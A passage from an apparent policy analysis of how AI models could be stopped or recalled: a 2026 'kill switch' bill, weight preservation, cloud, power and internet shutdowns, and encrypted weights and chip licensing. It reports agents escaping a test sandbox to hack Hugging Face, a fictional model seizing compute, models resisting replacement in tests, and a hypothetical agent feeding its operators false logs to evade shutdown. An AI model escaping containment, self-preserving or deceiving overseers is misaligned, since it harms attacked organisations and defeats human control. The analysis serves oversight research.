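*Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, defines a "deployment correction" as any restriction that a developer places on a model after release, and sorts these restrictions into five classes. The 2026 bill borrows this vocabulary. Under the U.S. House text, the Secretary must consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", with measures matched to how severe and immediate a risk is. The bill's list of measures is similar to the paper's but not identical.

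| Class in *Deployment Corrections* | What the developer might do | Counterpart in the 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Ban an account or admit only approved customers | Suspend an account, user or pattern of use |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | Throttle the model's speed, user access or computing |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter answers or turn off fine-tuning | Disable or restrict a capability |
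| Restrict uses | Bar high-stakes applications or cut off outside tools | No separate measure |
| Shut down | Remove, power off or destroy the model | Suspend or shut down, but preserve the weights |

The milder measures matter because a developer that can only choose between full service and none will hesitate to act. In one of the paper's invented cases, people use a model's agents to destabilise a small country's government. The developer cuts the number of prompts most customers can send per hour, but exempts emergency services and energy companies that it had approved in advance. It lifts the limit months later, after identifying the culprits. A full shutdown would also have stopped the agents, but it would have cut off the emergency services.

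Most of the paper's advice is about what to do before anything goes wrong. A developer should write down which evidence triggers which response, agree with important customers on a backup, and reserve the right in its contracts to interrupt the service. Partners that hold the weights should have to follow the developer's decisions. Someone must also have the authority to act. The paper gives the example of the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker on the line can pull to pause production.

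Another invented case shows why a shutdown power might save time. Between one and two in the morning, about 15 percent of a model's answers stop matching the questions. An automatic limit, set at 3 percent unsatisfactory answers, cuts off everyone except a small group of essential users. By five o'clock, the security team concludes that someone is tampering with requests. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, but a written plan lets the team leader shut the model down without them. The team later finds that the model itself was intercepting other users' requests to get more computing power. The developer then refuses to return to earlier versions until it has checked whether they would do the same.

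The scenario is fiction, and neither the paper nor the sponsors provide data comparing companies that rehearse a shutdown with companies that improvise one. The paper does give a real example of the losses delay can cause. In 2012 a fault in its trading software cost the American financial firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. A company could easily take that long just to work out who may stop a system.

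In June, Anthropic and its partners suspended two models within a day, which suggests that a large developer can already do what the bill would require. But by Anthropic's account, the government acted on a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, so the company did not have to detect a problem itself or work out which customers or abilities were dangerous. The bill's graduated measures would take more preparation than this suspension did.

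### Retirement as practice

Developers often switch off hosted models. Anthropic's list shows twenty versions retired between November 2024 and November 2026, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and five other models on December 11. These retirements use many of the procedures that an emergency shutdown would need, including notifying customers, listing replacements and making requests fail.

Planned retirements are far slower than an emergency shutdown. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, at least three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster when safety or compliance requires it. A smooth retirement therefore doesn't show that an immediate shutdown would be smooth.

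Resellers may also keep a model available after the developer has retired it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on its own service on April 20, 2026, but Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* set the shutdown there for August 23, four months later. Microsoft also has its own retirement rules for the OpenAI models on Azure. Such a delay is harmless for an ageing model, but in an emergency the developer would need contracts that let it override the reseller's schedule. This is why *Deployment Corrections* calls for partners to commit in advance.

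Retirement usually leaves a model's weights intact. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It noted that some users value particular models and that researchers want to study old ones. Anthropic also hopes preservation will reduce the risk that models behave badly to avoid being replaced, as some Claude models did in fictional test scenarios. Its most speculative reason is that models might have interests of their own. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process under these commitments, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

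In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights makes no exception for a model that turns out to be extremely dangerous. Anthropic might discover, months after release, that a model can design biological weapons. If it shut the model down but kept the weights, an intruder could still steal them or another AI system could copy them out. Haggstrom thinks that keeping the weights might then be unacceptably reckless, and that Anthropic should not have made a commitment it may need to break.

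The objection also applies to the federal bill, which would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the weights. A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested, as a compromise, keeping the dangerous model in a secure facility with no network connection, letting researchers study it there for a limited time, and then deleting it. An offline copy is probably much harder to steal than one loaded on servers in several clouds. But it has to remain secure for as long as it exists, and the bill sets no storage standard and no date after which a company may delete it.

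### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on difficult cybersecurity problems, with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay off the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first compromise to Saturday, July 11. Agents running on an internal research model carried out most of the break-in. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

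Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems and contained it without OpenAI's help. When it announced the attack on July 16, it didn't know which model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) left open whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in its own network on July 19, and staff began stopping the test runs. They connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day. OpenAI told the public on July 21, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

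Attribution therefore came nine days after the first compromise and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. A forum post, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company*, repeats a claim that OpenAI learned of the attack only when the FBI called on July 18 or 19. The post offers little support for this claim, which conflicts with OpenAI's account of its own alert. By either account, at least a week passed after the first compromise before anyone at OpenAI connected its agents with the attack.

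An OpenAI team had already noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, the company opened a security incident. It made repairs and then resumed the tests, because the leaders handling the response didn't know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI could have stopped its models at any point in those weeks, but the people with the authority to do so didn't understand what was happening, and a legal duty to maintain an off switch would not have changed that.

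The Secretary of Homeland Security could not have done much sooner either, because an order must name a company and nobody had connected OpenAI with the attack until July 20. The bill would give a developer 15 days after learning of a covered incident to report it, which is longer than the time between the first compromise and OpenAI's public statement.

Lieu's office nevertheless said that the bill addresses the problems caused by this incident. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the bill was not written in response to it. The bill's exclusions for structured testing and unreleased systems might still rule out the whole incident. OpenAI (2026) said in a July 28 update that it never intended to release the main model.

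The department could fix only part of this by itself. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity agency would determine which companies, models and incidents the law covers. But the bill directs the Secretary to update only the definitions of company and technology. A rule could perhaps cover unreleased models, but the testing exclusion is in the definition of an incident, so Congress would probably have to change it. A small amendment limiting the exclusion to tests that stay within their controlled environment would make Lieu's claim much more plausible.

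The episode supports the sponsors in one respect, because OpenAI still held the research model and could deactivate it, encrypt it and restrict researchers' access once it understood the problem. Nobody could have done that to a stolen copy. Hugging Face still had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials, because stopping the attacker's model would not have repaired either.

Hugging Face's investigation also gives a reason not to always prefer models that a developer can switch off. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

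### What partial reach is worth

Critics object that developers who obey the law would shut down their copies, but criminals with stolen copies, who pose the main danger, would not. The bill's supporters can reply that removing the largest source of use is worth doing even if some use continues. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, one of the groups that endorsed the bill, calls it a step in the right direction and says more work is needed.

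This reply is most convincing for accidents. If a model has a tendency to deceive its users or seize computing power, each additional task gives it another chance to do so, and the hosted service handles most of the tasks. Shutting that service down removes most of the chances at once. Outside copies would still pose some risk, but the people holding them would have to supply their own hardware, and few could run agents on anything like the developer's scale. Rep. Ted Lieu made a version of this point in August, arguing in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies without authorisation. A shutdown order could reach those models because their developers have kept the weights.

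The argument is less convincing for deliberate attacks, where the number of users matters less than who they are. An opportunist who relies on the hosted service may give up when it closes. A capable group planning an attack has good reason to get its own copy beforehand, because the developer can ban its account or shut down the service. If ten million ordinary customers lose access and that group does not, use falls much more than the danger does.

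The advantage may also shrink with time. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. Once that happens, an attacker can download an open-source model instead of stealing one from OpenAI, and a shutdown order to OpenAI will not affect that model.

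## The case for pursuing copies through the machines that run them

A copy that its developer cannot stop still needs disk space, suitable chips, electricity and, for most purposes, a network connection. Governments can find the companies that supply these things and serve them with legal orders, and supporters of this approach want them to do so. Even without a working off switch from the developer, a model-sharing site can delete a file, a cloud provider can close an account, a data-centre operator can switch off a rack of servers, a network carrier can disconnect the building, and a utility can cut its power.

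Pursuing copies through the machines that run them works best for large models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing hardware is a good target for regulation because officials can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because a few companies own most of it. The argument covers running frontier models as well as training them, but it is strongest for large-scale computing. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, points out that running a model takes far less computing than training it. The sites that could run a copy are therefore smaller, less visible and more numerous than the sites that could have produced it.

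### Taking down the file

Sites such as Hugging Face let anyone upload a model, and their terms of service allow the sites to remove one. Once a site decides to remove a model, it can do so within minutes. If the site refuses, the developer needs a legal claim, and the available claims don't fit model weights well.

Copyright offers the fastest procedure. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects a site from damages if it promptly takes down material after a copyright owner's notice, so many sites remove files before checking the claim. The uploader can object, and the site then normally restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner has sued. But it is doubtful whether copyright covers model weights, because American law protects works with a human author and an automated process produces the weights.

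Trade-secret law fits a theft better. The developer can ask a federal court for an injunction, and in extraordinary circumstances the court can order officers to seize property without warning the person who has it. The court must then hold a hearing within seven days. This is fast for a court, but the developer has to tell the judge who has the copy and, as far as it reasonably can, where it is. The claim also gets weaker as the file spreads, because the law protects only information that is still secret. A website hosting the file may also argue that its general immunity for users' uploads applies. That immunity excludes intellectual property claims, but Congress provided that the federal trade-secrets statute does not count as intellectual property law under other statutes.

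Neither claim is much use against an open-weight model. The developer gave the public permission to download it, and a permissive licence lets each downloader pass it on. A government would need its own legal authority to order the file removed, and even then the takedown would only be a withdrawal, which leaves copies already downloaded in place.

### Cutting off a cloud customer

Someone who has the file but no hardware to run it on will probably rent some. Heim and colleagues propose four roles for cloud companies. A provider would secure its customers' models against theft, keep records of who uses how much computing, verify customers' identities and activities, and enforce the rules by restricting customers who break them. They compare these roles with the duties of banks, which must identify their customers and act against illicit payments. One of their examples of enforcement is disabling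 an AI system that behaves like a computer worm.

Providers already have some of the necessary information. According to the paper, billing records and basic hardware data probably let them distinguish training from large-scale inference and estimate how much computing a customer has used. They cannot check finer details, such as what data went into a model, without access to the customer's code and data. They would presumably need the same access to tell whose model it is. A provider may be able to see that an account is running something very large on 32 chips, but a stolen model would look much like a legitimately downloaded one from outside.

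The records become more useful once investigators have a lead, such as the internet address an attack came from, because the provider can then link the address to an account, a means of payment and perhaps a person. The provider can also stop the machines and, because the customer's weights sit on its disks, lock or delete the weights, which few others in the chain can do. Locking or deleting them would be a true recall of that copy, though not of any backup elsewhere.

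In 2024, Heim and colleagues hoped to build on Executive Order 14110. Under that order, the US government planned to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed rules but never put them into effect, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The technical means still exist. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026) describes identity and access services that control who can use which cloud resources, and logging services that collect the data needed to detect anomalies and investigate incidents.

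A provider's contract usually lets it suspend an account for illegal use, which takes minutes or hours. When Anthropic asked its partners to cut off Fable 5 in June 2026, they acted the same day, but they were disabling a product they sold themselves and didn't have to find it among their customers' private workloads. If a provider refuses, a federal court can grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, initially for up to 14 days. In a partly similar case, Microsoft obtained such an order in February 2010 to cut off 277 internet domains that it linked to the Waledac botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Microsoft had a list of domains to give the judge, but a developer looking for a stolen model may not have the equivalent.

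How well this would catch a thief depends on how much computing a customer must use before the provider investigates. Heim and colleagues want providers to examine only customers who use enough computing for frontier AI, which limits the burden to a few corporations and protects everyone else's privacy. A private copy serving a handful of people would fall well below that threshold, as it would have under SB 1047's rules for computing clusters. A lower threshold would catch more copies, but providers would also end up examining universities, hospitals and start-ups that run large models for ordinary reasons. The proposal is therefore much more useful for acting on a known copy than for finding an unknown one.

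### Switching off the machines or the connection

A person who owns servers may keep them in a colocation data centre, where the operator supplies space, cooling and power. The operator usually can't log in to those machines, but it can turn off their electricity, and the lease may allow this if the customer breaks the law. A cooperative operator could do it within the hour. Otherwise the police need a warrant or the developer needs an injunction, and someone has to work out which rack to switch off so that other customers' machines stay on.

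Investigators can sometimes act on a machine remotely with a court's permission. In April 2021 the FBI deleted malicious programs that hackers had left on hundreds of email servers in the United States by sending commands through the hackers' back doors. Most of the servers' owners had done nothing wrong, and some didn't know about the programs. Agents might remove a stolen model in the same way if they knew which machines held it and had a way in. This would be harder if a machine's owner wanted to keep the model.

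Network carriers can isolate a building without entering it, but Colgan and colleagues are pessimistic about officials' ability to make them do it. A data centre may connect through several private companies, and officials would have to reach all of them because a single missed route would leave the system online. They also describe the legal powers as ill-suited, untested or both. For example, an American president can close wire communications facilities during a war or threat of war, but Congress granted that power long before the internet existed.

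Disconnection doesn't stop a model from running, either. It may be enough against an agent attacking other computers, since the agent needs the network to reach them, but it does little to stop a group with a copy in its own building from getting advice on making a weapon.

### Pulling the plug

Colgan and colleagues examined whether American authorities could quickly cut the power, which sounds like the one measure that would work on any machine. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials "could swiftly do so within the law". Their paper places cutting power at the top of a six-rung ladder of responses to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control, because it is the costliest and least precise response.

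| Rung | Response | Who must act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts or access tokens that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
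| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compel network companies to disconnect it | Transit providers, internet exchanges and colocation operators | Officials miss a route or lack a suitable legal power |
| 6 | Cut grid electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers outside the United States |

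Officials would reach the sixth rung only after the others had failed. The paper gives four reasons why that might happen: the developer won't act, the developer can't act, the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or nobody can agree in time that control has been lost. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. The failures might well happen together, so multiplying four small probabilities would be a mistake.

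In the paper's main scenario, a copy ends up outside the developer's control without being stolen. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed frontier model for private deployment, fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no operational control over the agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can access. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. Throughout, it feeds the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

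The AI Kill Switch Act would help little in this case. The firm probably earns far less than the bill's $500 million threshold, and the developer might well exceed it but cannot stop the agent. The Secretary of Homeland Security could therefore identify the right machines and still have no authority under the bill over anyone able to stop the agent. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticize current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

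But the firm in the scenario is also a victim, and once it saw convincing evidence, it would have every reason to have the data centre switch off the servers. A compulsory power cut would be needed only if the firm disputed the evidence or could not be reached, and the data-centre operator also refused to act. That could happen, but in a narrower set of circumstances than the scenario first suggests.

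If it did happen, the government would probably seek a shutdown order in court, according to the paper, and the order could fail in five ways. These include the difficulty of locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several uncertainties about the law and the institutions that would enforce it. Electricity rules exist mainly to keep customers supplied. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that their drafters did not foresee a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away and must lose power immediately. By the time a court acted, the agent might have copied itself to another site.

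Cutting a data centre's power remotely is easier to engineer than to authorise. In Texas, a 2025 law requires many large new electricity users to accept remote curtailment when the grid runs short. A grid operator could presumably use the same equipment for other reasons, such as stopping a rogue agent, but the law was written for power shortages.

Backup power is harder to overcome. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supplies. Batteries typically carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Gottlieb reports in *Data Centers and Outages* that after a substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025, data centres there used backup power for several days. Utilities also have to be careful about disconnecting a very large customer suddenly, because the drop in demand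 can destabilise the grid for everyone else.

Some new sites will barely use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 planned projects that would rely mainly on on-site power, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. A utility would have little or nothing to disconnect there. These sites still need fuel, and Axios reports that New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for one of the largest. Ordering a gas supplier to cut off a site might work if someone also stopped the diesel deliveries, but the shutdown would take days, and the authorities would want it done within minutes.

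The paper itself calls a grid cut "at best a weak backstop". It defends the measure only for a middle range of cases, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on identified hardware. It suggests that officials might disregard the legal obstacles in a true national emergency.

They also exclude agents that can quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. According to the paper, some agents seem able to move to almost any device, and shutting down the machine is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order. The agent's software can run on almost any device because it can be a small program that calls a model over the network, but the weights of the largest models need several specialised servers. An agent that has to bring its own weights is therefore easier to contain than one that can use somebody else's model, though it may still find spare servers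 before a judge can consider an application for a shutdown order.

### Emergency plans for copies in many places

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. It recommends regular exercises at AI companies, better tracking of computing resources, and stronger protection of model weights, and says governments should consider requiring companies to report incidents. Agreed thresholds would help utilities and data-centre operators as much as AI companies, because operators would know in advance what kind of evidence should make them act.

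Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, grades responses to a system that is actively resisting control. The mildest class is closer monitoring and isolating particular machines. The next is shutting down parts of the network and denying the system computing power. The most severe is shutting down electricity and industrial production, which means accepting catastrophic damage to avoid something worse. For accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise them, Gruetzemacher prefers automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. These could be in place before an incident and would be fairly easy to reset.

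Stopping the machines is only half of this plan. A resisting system might leave dormant copies on other devices and restart when the power returns, so Gruetzemacher wants responders to eliminate the threat before they lift any restrictions. That requires a recall as well as a shutdown, because cutting a building's power does not erase its disks, and someone still has to go in and wipe them.

Going from company to company becomes hopeless if copies have spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks whether the United States could act globally, alone and at short notice, against a system that threatened humanity or the government's survival. Vermeer considers three options and finds serious problems with each.

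The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A strong pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, and Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. Ordinary building materials would shield much of the equipment indoors, perhaps especially in data centres. The pulse could do more damage to the power grid than to this equipment, and people would need the grid to fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the operation for a first strike. Vermeer doubts that this option is viable and notes that cutting power to specific targets would probably be better when officials know what they are.

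Another option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer breaks down into three methods:

- **Routing.** The large backbone networks could all stop announcing the routes that traffic follows. The United States would need control of nearly all of these networks at the same moment, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. This makes the method more practical, and most lookups would fail after about a day. But a capable AI could store the numerical addresses and do without the names.
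- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links, so Vermeer considers a complete disconnection physically impossible in the time available.

All three methods would at best contain the system. People would still have to remove it from each machine and coordinate that work without the internet.

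The last option is to release other software against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would track it down and delete it. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are speculative. A hunter independent enough to delete the rogue AI might also escape control.

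Vermeer concludes that governments should plan with their partners in advance and focus mainly on prevention. This weakens the case for working through infrastructure less than it may seem to, because the paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres and suggests that planning could make rapid local, regional and national responses possible. The paper does rule out, fairly convincingly, a single measure that somebody could trigger after those responses had failed.

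### What export controls can reach

Export controls let the US government act without waiting for a court. Lawfare describes the June 2026 directive to Anthropic as the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips. The directive took effect within hours because the company still had the weights.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work, though "only at the right chokepoints". The published file is no longer a good chokepoint, because American export rules generally do not cover material that is already public, and a licence requirement could hardly be enforced against everyone with an internet connection. The Biden administration accepted as much in its January 2025 rule on AI exports, which, as Just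 Security notes, controlled the weights of closed models only. The same article predicts that controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective".

A better chokepoint is a company that supplies or serves the person running the model, for example by selling the chips, renting out the servers or hosting the file. Lawfare lists measures that the Trump administration has reportedly considered against Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They are a place on the Entity List, an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and possible sanctions. The Entity List restricts what others may supply to a company, so it could make Moonshot's next model harder to train without affecting a copy of the current one in Ohio. Liability for hosts would affect that copy directly if it ran on a commercial cloud. A company running it on its own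 servers might escape liability, depending on how the order defined hosting.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Their opposition matters in practice as well as politically, because the measures would depend on some of these companies cooperating. A narrower order, aimed at one model with a demonstrated dangerous ability, would probably meet less resistance and would be easier to carry out.

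Chips are the slowest chokepoint because a ban on new sales does not remove chips that a buyer already has. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds that controls limit the computing available to Chinese companies but did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. The controls may limit how many people a foreign copy can serve, but they are unlikely to shut it down.

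### Copies in other countries

An American court can order an American cloud company to close an account even if the servers are in Singapore, because the order binds the company. But Heim and colleagues think AI work will move to places with weaker oversight unless many countries adopt their scheme. Someone with an illegal copy has an even stronger reason to move than a company that wants to avoid paperwork.

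When the host country is friendly, its own police can seize the machine, but formal requests for legal assistance between governments often take months. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, has a faster procedure for evidence. Each member keeps a contact point open day and night, and members can ask one another to preserve computer data before sending a formal request. Stopping a program goes much further than preserving data, but a treaty on AI emergencies could use the same contact points and early requests for both.

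A shutdown clause in such a treaty would have to settle in advance what evidence a government must provide, how soon the other must act, and who pays if the alarm is false, because negotiating these terms during a crisis may take too long. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that participants needed international cooperation to manage models that crossed borders, but that negotiations were too slow. The governments in the exercises also depended on whatever information the developer chose to share, so officials might have to wait for facts before using even a well-drafted clause.

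China might have its own reasons to join. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) quotes President Xi Jinping calling for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" at a Politburo session that April. The paper also finds that China's emergency framework closely matches the safety policies of leading AI developers in its emphasis on testing models and planning safeguards beforehand. That makes a shared list of warning signs or a hotline easier to imagine, though allowing inspectors into each other's data centres would be a much larger step.

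If the host government refuses to help, the remaining tools are slow. Sanctions can punish a data-centre company and deter its bank, suppliers and foreign customers from dealing with it. That may be enough if the company makes most of its money abroad, but one that serves only its home market has less to lose. Gruetzemacher observes that a system spread across borders will require either coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty. Bombing or hacking a data centre might destroy one copy, but it would risk war, and other copies might remain.

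The hardest case is a copy that another state's intelligence service has stolen for its own use. No court can order that state to return it, and the state can run the model on its own machines and power supply. Diplomacy might still produce a promise not to use the model for certain purposes or pass it on to others, and the threat of sanctions might make the promise more credible. The state might keep such a promise out of self-interest, since it is unlikely to want criminals to have the model too. It would have much less reason to delete its own copy, and no easy way to prove that it had done so.

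## The case for making copies revocable before they leave

A court or a utility can act against a copy only after someone finds it. Some engineers and policy researchers therefore want developers and chipmakers to build in a control beforehand, so that a copy stops working when the developer or a regulator withdraws approval, whether or not the holder agrees. A licensed model running on a bank's own premises would then no longer be outside the developer's control. The control could be a key to the file, a feature of the chip, a property of the weights, or a piece of the model that the developer never releases.

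### Keeping the key to an encrypted copy

A developer can encrypt a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, before delivering it, but chips need the weights decrypted to run the model. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist but are not yet practical for large models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). The paper's reference design instead decrypts the weights inside an enclave, a protected area whose memory the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine, including the operating system.

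The enclave obtains the key through remote attestation, a cryptographic check by which a distant computer proves what hardware and software it is running. If a developer licensed a model to a bank, the exchange could go like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends the bank the encrypted file, and keeps the key on its own key server.
2. The bank starts the enclave. The hardware computes a hash of the program inside, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
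3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key, which never leaves the enclave, can open it.
4. The hardware signs a document containing the hash and the public key, using a secret built into the chip. The enclave sends this document to the key server.
5. The server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program the developer approved. If everything matches, it locks the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
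6. The enclave unlocks the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model.

The bank's staff could record all the traffic and still not have the key. If they swapped in a program that saved the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk, the hash would change and the server would refuse the request.

To revoke the copy, the developer tells the server to refuse the bank's future requests for the key. The bank still has the file but can't open it after the next restart. Until then, an enclave already running would continue, because it has the key in memory. The developer can limit this by having the approved program erase its key and request it again every 24 hours, say, using a clock that the bank can't turn back. Even if the bank disconnected the enclave from the network, the copy would run for at most a day.

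Shorter renewal intervals make revocation faster, but they also mean that a brief failure of the key server cuts off paying customers. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights, which gives attackers fewer chances to misuse it. Frequent renewals would conflict with this precaution by repeatedly bringing the server online.

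Unlike a carmaker recalling cars, a developer could make every encrypted copy of its model useless at once, including backups it didn't know about, by destroying every copy of the key.

This protection slows models only slightly on recent hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Blackwell GPUs protect the weights in memory and on the links between processors. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that running on GPUs with such protection slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights by under 7 percent and one with 70 billion by almost nothing.

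*Amulet* (2025) describes a workaround for devices without a protected GPU. An enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights, disguises them mathematically and passes the disguised version to an ordinary GPU. The GPU does the heavy calculation, and the enclave converts the results back. Disguising only some of the weights would be faster, but according to *MirageNet* (2026), an attacker can retrain just the disguised part and recover a working model.

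Encryption is most useful against leaks by licensees. Meta gave researchers LLaMA's weights unencrypted in 2023, so the leaked file was a working model. An encrypted file would have been useless to anyone who couldn't pass the attestation check. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes tying a licence to one device, so that even the licensee could not open the file on another machine.

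Refusing key requests does not stop a thief who obtains decrypted weights, because the thief can load them onto any suitable machine without contacting the key server. Developers normally train and fine-tune models outside enclaves, so readable copies exist before anyone encrypts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe an attacker who takes over a developer's cloud administrator account, edits one access policy and has the key service decrypt the weights. A developer could destroy its readable copies after encrypting the model, or train inside an enclave so that even its own staff never see the weights, but it would have to do either before the theft.

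Licensees also have the machine in their own building. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that an attacker with access to the surrounding hardware, such as another GPU on the same high-speed link, may be able to read weights from memory. In October 2025 academic researchers published *TEE.fail*, an attack that used physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the secrets that some processors use to sign attestation documents. An attacker would only have to succeed once. A bank is unlikely to try this on its own servers, but a criminal group that got a licence through a front company might.

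### Chips that need permission to run

Even a thief with readable weights needs chips to run them, so some proposals put the control in the chips. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*. The paper proposed that AI chips contain a small security module that checks for approved software and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence. RAND examined a similar idea, which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) summarises as "offline licensing".

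A licence of this kind could be a short file that names one chip and allows it a set amount of use, such as 90 days. The manufacturer or a regulator signs the file, and the chip checks the signature before it runs. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner supplies a new licence. The owner can load the file from a memory stick, so the chip needn't be online. The licensor revokes permission by not issuing the next file, so a thief could keep running a stolen model for up to 90 days after the theft is discovered.

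*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that firmware updates might add licences to current chips, but says this is very unlikely to be secure against states. Security cameras could help by revealing tampering, if the owner allowed them. A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or FlexHEG, would add a programmable device to enforce rules agreed by several governments and block forbidden work.

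Most methods for making copies revocable are still being researched. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assessed 20 mechanisms and found that most of the highly feasible ones monitor chips or support administrative enforcement. Hardware off-switches and licences that the chip itself enforces still need development.

Location checks are closer to use. In a common design, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. The check can confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, but it can't find a missing one. If someone extracted the chip's secret key,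 another computer could answer in its place. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it is unclear whether current chips could resist physical attempts to extract the key.

### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's objection

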